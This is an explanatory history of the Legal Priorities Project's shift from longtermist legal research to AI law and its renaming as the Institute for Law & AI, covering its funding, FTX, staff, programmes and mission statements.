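# How the Legal Priorities Project became the Institute for Law &amp; AI

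## What did the Legal Priorities Project do before it turned to AI?

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that researches the legal problems AI raises and advises policymakers on them. Until about the end of 2023 it was called the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) and had a much wider remit. LPP was a small research nonprofit, started by people at Harvard Law School, and its staff asked which legal work would do the most for people not yet born. Besides AI, they wrote about engineered pandemics, constitutional clauses on future generations, extreme climate change and how American agencies value distant disasters.

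LPP came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, then fund them or carry them out. They usually compare problems by size, by how few people already work on them, and by how much extra work would help. Many hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The main argument is that far more people may live in the coming centuries than are alive now, so even a small improvement in their prospects could outweigh a large one today. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Martinez and Winter (2022) gave the name "legal longtermism" to the claim that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future.

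Longtermists worry most about existential risks. LPP used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow might count, but a war that killed half of humanity would not if civilisation later recovered. One suspected source of such risks is transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

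### Founding

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came up in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018, according to the project's introductory post two years later. Christoph Winter led the project while teaching law at ITAM, a university in Mexico, and holding a visiting post at Harvard. The other founding members were Cullen O'Keefe, of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI); Eric Martínez, at MIT; and Jonas Schuett, at Goethe University Frankfurt. Schuett now publishes as Jonas Freund. His GovAI staff page, *Jonas Freund*, lists a doctorate from Goethe University and a seat on LawAI's board.

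Accounts of when LPP began differ, mostly because their writers count from different events. In a review of its work in 2022, the Legal Priorities Project put its "inception in late 2019". *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI's present description of itself, also gives 2019, when Winter and Martínez met and launched the project with help from O'Keefe and Freund. The EA Forum's topic page, *Institute for Law and AI*, gives 2020. The only event with an exact date is the public announcement, *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*, which Schuett (2020) posted on 30 August 2020. By then the founders had already registered a charity, raised two rounds of money, held a seminar at Harvard Law School and run a first summer fellowship.

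The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* also begin in 2020, when LPP spent $50,388. The legal entity could have existed in 2019 without appearing there, because very small nonprofits file only a short electronic notice, which ProPublica leaves out. LPP most likely began as a student discussion in 2018, started organised work in late 2019 and launched publicly in August 2020.

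### The 2021 research agenda

The founders wanted to establish a new field, which they called legal priorities research. Researchers would work at two levels, the upper one being to decide which problems legal scholars should take on and the lower one being to do the legal research on those problems. In Hear This Idea's interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter explained that the aim was to find the biggest problems in the world and apply legal tools to them, rather than to find the biggest problems within the law. On this view, a tax scholar who knows which defect in the tax code is worst might still be working on the wrong subject.

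In January 2021, LPP published a long research agenda that made its case for ranking research topics. The National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a webinar briefing packet, reprints the introduction and part of the AI chapter. LPP started from the claim that technology had, for the first time, put the future of sentient life in the hands of people now living. It argued that lawyers have a reason to act for future generations because they have no voice in present political and economic systems. Because some dangers are much greater than others and legal scholars are few, LPP considered the choice of topic one of the main factors in how much good legal research does, and it thought the profession had neglected that choice.

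The weak point is whether anyone can rank such problems reliably, and the authors conceded "high degrees of both normative and empirical uncertainty". They offered a set of criteria and asked for criticism. Winter also separated the ranking from the philosophy behind it. A scholar who cared only about people alive today could rank problems too, but would presumably produce a different list. Winter asked scholars to state their assumptions.

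*Legal Priorities Research*, by Winter, Schuett and eight colleagues, named four focus areas: AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research. Synthetic biology covered the risk of engineered pathogens. Institutional design concerned how governments and other bodies make decisions. Meta-research covered problems legal researchers face when setting priorities, such as whether to work on national, comparative or international law. The paper left two more areas, space governance and animal law, for later comparison.

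LPP's list of areas remained open to change. At its launch in 2020, LPP named extreme climate risk as one of its four areas. The agenda replaced climate risk with meta-research, though a researcher later wrote a climate chapter. When a reader of the launch post asked about nuclear war, LPP replied that it was considering nuclear security but that the subject might be less neglected than the others.

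AI was one of the project's topics throughout. The launch post listed it first, and the agenda covered it in the first of its chapters on particular problems. The agenda described a general consensus among people who rank global problems that shaping AI was one of the most pressing, but found surprisingly little legal research on AI's long-term effects. It cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and advised readers not to rely on the exact figure.

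The chapter, as the National Academies reprinted it, divides existential risks from AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Accidents are unintended harmful behaviour by a system. The authors thought law could help prevent them by making developers adopt technical safety methods, or by slowing development until they meet a standard. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as a terrorist group using autonomous weapons or an authoritarian government using AI surveillance to suppress opposition permanently. Structural risks arise when AI destabilises the world around it. For example, if two countries each expect a decisive advantage from developing advanced AI first, both have a motive to cut corners on safety, even if neither wants an accident. The authors set out legal questions under each heading, including whether existing criminal law already punishes someone who raises the risk of a catastrophe,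 whether treaties could ban some military uses of AI, and whether replacing judges with machines would freeze today's values into the courts.

### Staff, money and research in 2022

LPP was still small in 2022. It reported a core team of 6.1 full-time equivalents, with 3.6 in research, 1.1 in events and outreach, and 1.4 in operations and management. The staff worked remotely. LPP reported spending about $1.1 million that year, which agrees with the $1,144,643 in the tax filings that ProPublica collects. It had spent $439,049 in 2021.

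For that money, by its own count, LPP had seven peer-reviewed papers accepted, added seven working papers to its series for a total of eighteen, and had one book under contract with Oxford University Press. It judged this output "much higher than typical legal academic research groups of similar size", based on its staff's experience rather than published figures. Judging by their titles, only three of the fourteen academic papers in the 2022 review are about AI, covering artificial judges, risk management in AI companies and military AI. Most of the rest concern future generations or catastrophic risk in general. The titles somewhat understate the AI work, because staff also worked on internal reports that year about priorities in AI and biosecurity, and LPP had already begun to move toward AI.

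The work on future generations included a survey of 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world, which Martínez and Winter carried out mainly in 2021. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should. Martínez and Winter reported that respondents wanted people in the far future to have two and a half to three times the protection they thought the law now gives them, or roughly what they thought living people already receive. Of the respondents, 74.5 percent agreed that law can predictably and feasibly influence the world at least a hundred years out, and 40.9 percent said the same of a thousand years. The Environmental Law Institute reported that 68 percent saw a reasonable legal basis for giving standing, the right to bring a case, to people living up to a century from now.

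The survey shows that law professors did not find the idea of legal protection for future people absurd, but it does not support Martínez and Winter's conclusion that legal longtermism amounts to common sense and even "a democratic mandate". Respondents rated each group separately and also wanted more protection for living people, animals and foreigners, so their scores do not show what they would give up for the far future. They were also more confident in environmental law than in law as a whole, which cannot be right if environmental law is part of law. Winter told Hear This Idea that this might be explained by the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific claim more likely than the general one that contains it. Fewer respondents thought law could help with AI (56 percent) than with climate change (84 percent), according to Riley Harris's summary of the paper.

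In an LPP working paper, Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found that about a third of constitutions in force mention future generations. These mentions may have little effect. Winter pointed out that the constitutions of Nigeria and South Sudan provide for funds for future generations, but neither state ever set them up. Winter's best guess was that clauses tying future people's rights to those of living people would work better.

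A third project was a writing competition that LPP ran in 2022 on how to improve cost-benefit analysis for existential and catastrophic risks. When American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of a planned regulation, they discount future harms. At a yearly discount rate of 3 percent, a billion dollars of damage a century away counts as about $52 million today. Low-probability disasters are already hard to fit into this method, and discounting gives the distant ones even less weight. The judges, who included a Harvard law professor and a retired branch chief from the White House office that reviews regulations, awarded six prizes of between $2,500 and $30,000. First prize went to Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former LPP summer fellow, for a paper on how agencies handle catastrophic risk and uncertainty. The judging was anonymous, and LPP's staff took no part in it. LPP later listed the competition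 among its possible mistakes because timing and coordination problems might limit its effect.

### Whom LPP tried to reach

LPP also did what it called field building, which meant drawing people into a research area through fellowships, courses, events and prizes. It needed to find younger people because the field had almost no senior ones. When LPP advertised four senior research posts in early 2022, it received 79 applications and made one hire. Most of the applicants were well qualified but new to its priorities.

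The main effort that year was the Legal Priorities Summer Institute, a week in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) described the intended audience as "altruistically-minded" in an overview of its programmes. The week included talks on catastrophic climate change and on using lawsuits to reduce biological risk, a panel on AI governance and a careers workshop. It drew 473 applicants. Of these, 42 percent came from law schools LPP counted among the world's top twenty, and 402, or 85 percent, had little or no previous exposure to longtermism.

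LPP admitted 35 people from eighteen countries, of whom only 14, or 40 percent, were newcomers to longtermism. About 3.5 percent of the newcomers who applied got a place, compared with about 30 percent of applicants who already knew the ideas. The organisers may have favoured applicants who knew the subject, or those applicants may have written better applications. The published figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

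LPP's research fellowship was smaller and longer, lasting eight to ten weeks. It took six people in 2020 and fifteen in 2021, and in both years LPP encouraged applicants to propose their own topics. The topics fellows chose in 2021 included the economic regulation of AI, the law of extreme climate change, and how American states count their populations when they draw electoral districts. The *Stanford Law Review* accepted the paper on electoral districts.

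In June 2022 LPP and Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg held what LPP called the first conference on longtermism and the law. About thirty people came, and on average they rated their willingness to recommend it to a colleague at 8.9 out of 10. But in its review of the year, LPP wrote that the conference might have been too broad, and that it would consider events on narrower questions, "such as the legal regulation of catastrophic risks from large language models".

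## Why did the organisation narrow its work to AI?

The founders gave their fullest reasons in May 2023, in the "Future research" part of the Legal Priorities Project's review of 2022. The organisation wrote that it had started moving toward AI in 2022 and that AI would become more central in 2023. It did not mention a new name or say that it would drop every other subject. It listed five developments as reasons for a new theory of change, meaning an account of how its research leads to the results it wants. Three concerned AI, and the other two concerned longtermism and future generations, the subjects of much of its academic work until then.

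### Five developments

LPP now expected transformative AI much sooner than before. It gave no date, but cited recent breakthroughs and a 2023 analysis by Wynroe and colleagues. In a footnote, it called the new focus on shorter timelines "an update we did not anticipate 2.5 years ago", roughly when the founders were finishing their research agenda.

AI timelines matter because much of LPP's earlier work could only produce results slowly. A law professor might read about future generations, take up the subject and train students in it, and one of those students might influence a court twenty years later. That plan is reasonable if transformative AI is forty years away, but not if it is ten.

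LPP also wrote that legal scholars and policymakers had taken AI more seriously since the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4. Some of them might now take an interest in misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Others might recognise that AI is powerful but ignore misalignment and lock in hazardous policies. LPP thought it should do more on AI in either case. This argument seems sound, although one that reaches the same conclusion whatever happens deserves some suspicion. Legal advice can do more good once officials start writing rules.

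It helped that researchers had begun to agree on what those rules might contain. LPP's examples were safety evaluations, which test what a model can and will do, and compute governance, which controls access to the computing power large models need. Lawyers can do more with proposals like these than with a general worry about AI. They can ask, for instance, whether an agency already has the power to require a test, or whether a court would strike the requirement down.

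The reason least related to AI was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors. Fortune (2022) reported that he had committed to giving away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion, partly through the FTX Future Fund. LPP wrote that legal academics and policymakers had since become "less receptive to work explicitly focusing on longtermism". It offered no evidence for this, though its staff were talking to both groups and were in a position to notice.

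Finally, by its own assessment, LPP had already made much of its case about future generations, and it expected further research on them to bring diminishing returns. Its staff had contributed research to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which gather existing international obligations into one document. They had also worked on a British bill and a United Nations declaration.

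The claim of success also seems to conflict with the claim that audiences had grown wary of longtermism. Both could be true if people like the idea of protecting future generations but distrust the word "longtermism" or its associations.

### What LPP decided to change

LPP concluded that it should give more weight to reducing existential risk than to other ways of improving the long-run future, and more weight to AI than to other existential risks. Most of its other decisions followed from expecting advanced AI to arrive sooner than it had previously thought.

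LPP wanted to work on specific interventions and spend less time on theoretical papers. It hoped to produce legal advice that people could act on soon, such as advice that would help leading AI companies put alignment methods into practice. In one planned paper, Christoph Winter and Matthijs Maas, whom LPP had hired in 2022 as a senior research fellow in law and AI, would ask whether existing law already obliges developers of large language models to carry out safety evaluations. They meant to consider the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a grave danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it, and the harm that such a broad duty might do.

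LPP turned to American law because it also expected that if transformative AI arrived soon, an American company would probably build it. It wanted to study the parts of American law that could help or block regulation. These included the First Amendment's protection of speech; Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post; and the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. LPP said it would keep watching other countries and international law, but it hoped its next senior hire would be trained in American law.

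Because it expected short timelines, LPP also favoured reports and primers over journal articles, since it could deliver them faster and write them for particular decision-makers. It planned fewer studies like the survey of law professors. It called these "field-building inspired research" and said they came from a strategy that assumed longer timelines. Fellowships would continue, but LPP and its partner organisations would now set most of the topics.

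LPP gave a different reason, diminishing returns, for deciding not to start major new projects on general legal protection for future generations. It left itself free to take up good opportunities.

LPP did not attribute any single change to the FTX collapse. Wariness of longtermism was a reason to stop writing about it, but neither that wariness nor diminishing returns from work on future generations favoured AI over pandemics or nuclear war. The case for AI therefore depended on the three developments concerning AI, especially timelines. If LPP had been badly wrong about timelines, it would have had much less reason to concentrate on American law or to prefer quick reports to academic research.

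LPP based these choices on an idea it called the Most Important Case Hypothesis. It holds that most of a law's effect on society may come from a small number of extremely important cases rather than from how well the law works on average. Suppose a liability rule is slightly clumsy in thousands of ordinary software disputes but makes one disastrous AI release less likely. If the hypothesis is right, the rule could be a good one, and analysts should spend most of their time analysing the disaster. LPP wanted to describe such scenarios in detail and have forecasters estimate how a proposed law would change their probability. It admitted that the hypothesis might fail entirely, and expected to spend most of its research time on more traditional legal analysis.

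LPP's plans for 2023 still included subjects other than AI. Laurens Prins, its head of legal strategies, was writing an internal report on legal ways to reduce biological risk. Winter, Eric Martínez and Piotr Bystranowski were working on experiments in which real judges would decide the same cases under different laws. The scenarios included pandemics and climate change as well as AI. In May 2023 LPP was therefore planning to prioritise AI, but not to work on it exclusively.

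### LawAI's later account

LawAI now says that after exploring problems "ranging from pandemic preparedness to institutional design", its staff became convinced that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge of the time. It says they also saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research on AI, and so decided to work exclusively on it.

Both accounts attribute the change to comparing problems, which the founders had set out to do in 2021. In both, AI took priority over subjects that LPP had worked on.

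But the later account leaves out longtermism, effective altruism and FTX. It also omits the shorter AI timelines that were a large part of the argument in 2023, and the view that work on future generations was reaching diminishing returns. Although it includes the conclusion that AI was the better choice, it leaves out LPP's judgment that one of its main subjects had become harder to promote.

LawAI's account leaves things out partly because it is a short passage on a page that introduces the organisation. It may also omit longtermism because people at the organisation had concluded in 2023 that the word put their audience off, though LawAI does not give its reasons for the omission.

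A smaller puzzle is why the five developments of 2023 did not include the research gap. The founders had noted in their 2021 agenda that there was little legal research on AI's long-term effects, but in 2023 they stressed that legal scholars were becoming more interested in AI. These points are compatible because interest can grow faster than careful research. A research gap also matters more once legislators want answers.

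### Did money drive the change?

Neither account gives money as a reason, but LPP had cause to worry about it. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. By July of that year, its Future Fund had granted LPP nearly $1.2 million, according to the EA Forum's topic page, slightly more than LPP spent in all of 2022. A grant of $480,000 was for two new hires and the summer institute in Oxford, and another of $700,000 was for a year of salaries and running costs. The other funders on the page had given much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just over $260,000 and Effective Altruism Funds just over $130,000.

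It is unclear from the topic page and LPP's public review whether the Future Fund paid in full before it collapsed, though LPP offered major donors and close collaborators a longer version of the review with confidential updates. Much of the money probably arrived. In the tax figures that ProPublica collects, LPP's contributions rose from $750,428 in 2021 to $1,458,617 in 2022, and no other funder on the topic page had given on a similar scale. The summer institute also went ahead, with funding that LPP said became available in late April. This does not prove that the Future Fund paid, because a charity may count a grant as income when the donor promises it.

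Grantees who had already received the money could not be sure of keeping it. People handling a bankruptcy can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, which is called clawback. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to Molly's EA Forum post *FTX Examiner Report*. The estate sued others, including a nonprofit in Berkeley (Lever 2024, *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations*). The deadline for the estate to bring new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

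None of these accounts mentions LPP, but its net assets fell by about $502,000 in 2023, although it spent only $153,354 more than it took in that year. ProPublica's summary does not explain the remaining drop of roughly $348,000. LPP may have returned money to the FTX estate or written off a grant it never received, but an ordinary accounting correction could have had the same effect.

LPP's finances worsened in 2023, whatever the cause. It had hoped to raise at least $1.1 million, but contributions fell by two fifths, to $870,664, while spending hardly changed. It ended the year with net assets worth about ten weeks of expenses. LPP had already said in its review that it relied mainly on large funders within effective altruism, some of which had recently "scaled down their grantmaking", and that it wanted a wider range of donors.

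Some of the money still available was for AI. Open Philanthropy, another large funder connected with effective altruism, recommended $75,000 for a summer research fellowship in law and AI, and $170,000 in general support for what it described as legal research to reduce existential risks from AI and biosecurity threats. Its notices do not date these grants, but they were probably made in 2023, because LPP's earlier fellowships had not been limited to AI and its plans for 2023 included a new fellowship. Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project* dates a third grant, of $34,000, to February 2023 and gives its purpose as research on high-impact litigation in South Asia, on causes such as animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety. If all three grants were made in 2023, they came to about a third of LPP's contributions that year.

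LPP was also discussing whether to sell research services, mainly to organisations concerned with advanced AI. Its tax figures show $92,650 in income from services in 2023 and none in earlier years, but do not identify the customers.

The general support also covered biosecurity, and the litigation grant extended to animal rights, so these grants do not look like a funder's attempt to push LPP out of its other fields. The Future Fund had described LPP as a longtermist organisation and paid for its general running costs. When the fund collapsed, LPP lost a large supporter of its broader programme, but nothing suggests that the fund had been holding LPP back from AI.

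Timing is the best evidence against money as the original cause. LPP advertised its senior research posts in early 2022, and the one person it hired, Maas, specialised in AI. Maas published an introduction to strategies for governing transformative AI on 2 July 2022, four months before FTX failed. LPP also spent significant time that year on its reports on priorities in AI and biosecurity, which it planned to publish in 2023. It said that conversations with policymakers had helped it choose better topics in the second half of the year. The same dates count against ChatGPT as the original cause, since OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. These events could only have strengthened a move already under way.

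LPP's board may also have influenced the decision. In 2022 three of its five members worked at OpenAI or GovAI, including Jade Leung of OpenAI, who joined that March. They were probably more inclined than most lawyers to see AI as urgent, though LPP did not describe how the board influenced its choices.

In the spring of 2023, when it already had a new strategy to justify, LPP dated the shift to 2022 without giving a month. That early shift was partial, since LPP was still hiring for international law and paying for research on biological risk in 2022. It later decided to work only on AI, around the end of a year in which it had lost two fifths of its contributions and most of its reserves. The earlier shift therefore does not rule out money as a reason for that decision.

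## When did the name change, and what else changed with it?

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) between 28 November 2023 and 7 February 2024. LPP used its old name on 8 November in a statement to a Senate forum on AI. On 28 November its senior research fellow, Matthijs Maas, posted three new reports on the EA Forum as LPP's work and linked to LPP's old website. On 7 February an account with the new name advertised a summer fellowship on the EA Forum, in a post that described LawAI as "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". The EA Forum's topic page gives the dates of both posts.

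That leaves a gap of ten weeks. The organisation may have announced the new name in a newsletter or on social media, but it does not seem to have done so on the EA Forum, where LPP had announced its launch, research agenda and prizes. LawAI's February notice about the fellowship explained the name only in brackets, so the change was probably not brand new by then. It seems most likely to have happened in December or January.

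Other records do not narrow down the date much. Tax returns cover whole calendar years, and the charity's registered name never changed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) still listed the Legal Priorities Project in its grant round for the second half of 2023, but a funder may keep the name used on the application.

### The new name on old work

LawAI's website is a poor guide to the date of the name change because the organisation has put its new name on earlier work. The site lists a commentary from June 2023 as "LawAI's Thoughts on Proposed Updates to U.S. Federal Benefit-Cost Analysis". Staff were still calling themselves the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) five months later, so someone must have changed the title afterwards. The commentary also belongs to LPP's wider programme. During its 2022 writing competition on cost-benefit analysis, LPP told a forum user that it planned to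 draft comments after the competition ended.

The list of publications goes back at least to March 2021, and all the entries from then to January 2022 are about AI, with titles on certification, antitrust law and artificial judges. Someone who knew the organisation only from those entries might conclude that it had always worked only on AI. LawAI names Jonas Freund as the author of an August 2021 article on the scope of AI regulation, although it still called him Jonas Schuett in its tax return for 2024.

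The three reports that Maas posted in November 2023 show how this can mislead. They belong to the AI Foundations Reports, a series LPP began that September with a review of proposals for international AI institutions. Maas's reports review the literature on metaphors for AI, the key terms in AI governance, and the field's research as a whole. The last, *Advanced AI governance*, sorts existing work into studies of the problem, studies of who could act on it and how, and concrete policy proposals. Maas announced the three reports as part of LPP's series.

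All three now appear on LawAI's site, which dates two of them to October 2023 and *Advanced AI governance* to November. That report's publisher was called LPP at the time. Citing it as a LawAI publication of November 2023 is reasonable, because LawAI is the publisher's present name, but the citation is not evidence that anyone was using the name then.

### What stayed the same

The Legal Priorities Project remained the same legal entity when it became the Institute for Law and AI. Its 2024 tax return, available on Siviq, a website that republishes American charities' tax data, gives its registered name as Legal Priorities Inc and its public, or "doing business as", name as the Institute for Law and AI. The charity reported no significant change to its governing documents that year.

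The tax identification number also stayed the same. It appears on LawAI's donation page, *Institute for Law & AI*, and Charity Navigator shows LawAI's mission statement under the name Legal Priorities Inc. LawAI therefore did not need a new tax exemption, and it began with whatever money LPP had left. The donation page still carries an undated comment from a supporter "excited by all the cause areas this nonprofit can support".

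The leadership carried over as well. Every return from 2020 to 2024 that ProPublica collects lists Christoph Winter as president and Eric Martínez as treasurer. Both were still on the board, along with Freund, at the time of LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. In that report, Winter wrote that LawAI was entering its eighth year, counting from the founders' discussions in 2019 rather than from the name change.

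The board changed both before and after the renaming. Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung left it in September 2023, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined in April 2024. At LawAI, O'Keefe later became director of research, and Mackenzie Arnold, whom LPP had hired in 2022, became director of US policy. Maas is still a senior research fellow. Alfredo Parra, who had run operations and then served as chief of staff, left in May 2024. Laurens Prins, who had been writing LPP's report on legal ways to reduce biological risk, is not on the 2025 team list.

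The change is clearest in the official statement of purpose. In LPP's return for 2022, which Intellispect excerpts, the mission was legal research on "the world's most pressing problems", and LPP wrote that this currently led it to focus on protecting future generations. In the 2024 return, the mission is research and advice on the legal challenges of AI. Siviq also shows a version that combines the AI mission with a vision of "safe and beneficial outcomes from transformative AI". This version probably comes from the 2023 return, because the wording in the 2022 and 2024 returns is different. It would not date the change more precisely, since charities write their returns after the year has ended.

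### What happened to LPP's programmes

The summer research fellowship narrowed to AI before the organization changed its name. In 2020 and 2021, fellows had proposed topics from across LPP's agenda, but in 2023 LPP advertised a Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI, with a stipend of $10,000 for eight to twelve weeks. LawAI advertised the same terms in February 2024. Applicants could still suggest their own topics, as long as these concerned the risks of transformative AI. Nine fellows took part that summer.

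LawAI appears to have brought back the Legal Priorities Summer Institute with a narrower subject, though it does not say so. LPP held its institute in Oxford in 2022. In 2025 LawAI ran a five-day Summer Institute on Law and AI in Airlie, Virginia, with talks and small discussion groups on subjects such as liability, insurance and export controls. The format and much of the audience were similar, though the 2025 event was also open to established academics. But LawAI described it as one of three events it had "launched" in 2025, without mentioning Oxford, and reported no such event among its outreach work for 2024.

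LPP's conference on longtermism and the law has no obvious successor. LPP had thought the conference might be too broad, and LawAI's newer events are much more specific, such as a two-day workshop on how to build AI agents that obey the law and the Cambridge Forum on Law and AI, which is about European AI law. LPP's Law & Longtermism Network is also missing from the programmes in LawAI's 2025 report. The organisation may have closed it, or members may have carried on without LawAI's support.

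The biological risk programme seems to have ended. LPP was still working on the subject in May 2023. Judging by their titles, none of the publications LawAI lists from that month to May 2024 are about it, and biosecurity is not among its teams' areas of work in 2025. It is unclear whether LPP finished the report that Prins was writing, or shared it privately.

Most of this narrowing began before the name changed. LPP's last forum posts, in autumn 2023, were mainly about AI, including one for a "Law & AI Dinner" at an effective altruism conference in Boston. In September, though, it also shared a summary of its survey on future generations.

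### Where the money came from

LPP was short of money when it changed its name. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, was one large source of support in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recorded $302,900 from Tallinn for LPP, in two instalments, through its Lightspeed Grants programme. If both instalments arrived in 2023, they made up more than a third of that year's contributions.

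In 2024 the organisation's income rose from less than $1 million to $7.85 million. Most of the increase came from the National Philanthropic Trust. Grantable, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists $4,974,689 from the trust, almost two thirds of LawAI's contributions for the year. The trust manages donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities, so the filing does not show whose money it was. Grantable also lists a $75,000 grant from Good Ventures for the summer fellowship under 2024. This looks like the grant that Open Philanthropy recommended to LPP. If so, it may have come a year later than its wording suggests.

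The filings do not show that the new name caused this growth, since they give neither the month of the gift nor any reason for it. The donor may have wanted to pay for legal work on AI, and LPP had already made AI its priority in 2023. The donor may equally have known the staff for years, or have become more worried about AI, as many other people did.

LawAI spent $2.06 million in 2024, 84 percent more than LPP had spent the year before. The only cost that clearly looks like part of the new identity was $106,151 paid to a British studio for website design. LawAI spent $1.15 million on research, $218,716 on outreach, and $34,676 on advising policymakers, civil society groups and companies. The figure for advice may be low because staff counted the underlying legal work as research. LawAI also earned $151,273 from selling research services, a business LPP had started in 2023.

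LawAI ended 2024 with net assets of about $6 million. In 2025 its expenses rose again, to $5.1 million. The 2024 reserves would have lasted about fourteen months at that rate, so it still needed new donations. About 71 percent of the 2025 spending went on staff. LawAI thanked foundations and individual donors in its annual report but did not name them or give its income for the year.

### Three teams

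At the start of 2023, the Legal Priorities Project had a core team of 6.7 full-time equivalents. LawAI's core team grew from 20 to 28 people during 2025. The 2023 figure isn't a headcount, so the comparison is approximate.

LawAI now divides its research among three teams. One of them, US Law and Policy, does much of the work LPP said in May 2023 it wanted to do. Its lawyers study which powers over AI American regulators already have and which they lack. They also work on compute thresholds, rules that apply to an AI model once its developer has used more than a set amount of computing power. The team also studies liability and insurance. Liability lets courts fit compensation to the harm that happened, and the prospect of paying it gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

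The EU Law team works on the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, months after the name change. The team focuses on the rules for general-purpose models, such as the large models behind chatbots, and on how officials will enforce them. It is writing a detailed commentary on these rules with the University of Cambridge and began publishing chapters in early 2026. LPP's 2023 plans prioritized American law, so the EU Law team is a later addition to its strategy.

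Legal Frontiers, which O'Keefe leads, most resembles the old LPP, because its members choose problems they expect to matter later. Their main idea is law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal actions. Such an agent would refuse a company's order to destroy evidence, just as a human employee should. In December 2025, Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extended the idea to treaties, asking whether states could make their promises more credible by using agents that comply with the treaties those states sign. In another paper, Alan Rozenshtein considers whether AI could remove the human limits on a president's control of the executive branch.

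LPP's staff had worked remotely, and LawAI's 2024 fellowship was still fully remote. By 2025 LawAI had two main locations, Washington and Cambridge, and it brought fellows to one of them for a week. Its US postal address is still in Boston.

LawAI reported 6,089 fellowship applications in 2025, 9.5 times the 638 it reported for 2024. This somewhat overstates the growth in interest, because the 2025 total appears to include a new winter fellowship as well as the summer one. The summer fellowship alone drew 4,971 applications, nearly eight times the 2024 figure.

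### Plans for 2026

LawAI planned to organise its work in 2026 around what it calls "radical optionality", which means giving governments the information, staff and legal powers they would need to act quickly on AI later, without settling every rule now. The approach responds to the risk that lawmakers may block useful technology if they regulate too early, or may lose the ability to control it if they wait. LawAI also wanted to expand its research on automated governance, the use of AI for tasks such as checking whether companies comply with regulations.

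The organisation expected to grow by half in each of the next two years, from 28 people to about 63. It was looking for directors of talent, programmes and automated governance, and had taken more office space in Cambridge. It was also setting up legal entities in Britain and the European Union. Until then, LawAI had grown entirely within the charity that the founders registered as Legal Priorities Inc.

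## How did the organisation describe its work to policymakers?

In May 2023 the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) described itself as a research and field-building project whose work "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations". LawAI now says it believes that "sound legal analysis will promote security, welfare, and the rule of law". These descriptions differ so much that an official who read only the two of them would probably not realise they came from the same organisation.

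### The two mission statements

LPP had changed its wording before. The mission in its 2022 tax return, research on "the world's most pressing problems", dated from Schuett's 2020 launch post. By June 2023, LPP had added that rapid progress towards transformative AI had led it to focus more on AI. That addition survives in a copy of a fellowship notice on LatestLaws, a legal news site.

LawAI's version goes further and replaces "existential risk" altogether with "security". Governments have ministries, budgets and committees for security, but hardly any have one for human extinction. The older term was already in use in Washington, though. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires federal agencies to assess existential risk, as Bliss notes in *Existential Advocacy* (2024). "Security" is easier to accept but vaguer. It covers both a stolen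 password and an engineered plague, so a reader cannot tell how large a disaster LawAI has in mind.

The Institute for Law & AI refers to "welfare" where LPP referred to "the flourishing of future generations", and the new term does not specify a generation. A legislator can support the welfare of constituents without first deciding how much people in the year 2500 should count.

LPP's statement had no equivalent of "the rule of law". Almost everyone in government claims to support the rule of law, and it gives LawAI a reason to examine what governments, as well as companies, do with AI.

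LPP also said it wanted to "build a field that shares these priorities". An official might reasonably have wondered whether a legal memo from LPP was part of that effort. LawAI still considers training and connecting lawyers core to its mission, but it now describes the people it wants by their knowledge of legal doctrine, technology and policy rather than their priorities.

### From supplying research to drafting bills

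In its plans for 2023, the Legal Priorities Project wrote that it was better placed to supply research to people already working on policy than to convince policymakers itself. Its policy experience was limited. It would get more directly involved only if the likely benefits were high and the risks low. Those risks included polarising the debate, spreading information that could help someone do harm, and locking in a poor policy.

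LPP also worried about the "unilateralist curse", in which the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If ten groups could each launch a campaign and nine think it would backfire, the tenth may still launch it. To avoid this, LPP planned to coordinate with others and join existing policy efforts rather than start its own. It had also adjusted its arguments and tone to avoid "poisoning the well", or putting officials off the subject before anyone else could raise it.

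A footnote in the same review shows that LPP's reasons for choosing a project could differ from the reasons it gave officials. LPP meant to compare possible laws by weighing their costs and benefits from a longtermist perspective. It treated the choice of argument to use in practice as a separate question, and cited Thornley and Shulman, who recommend appealing to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This is not dishonest, since a flood barrier may be worth its price to people alive today even if the engineer mainly cares about their great-grandchildren.

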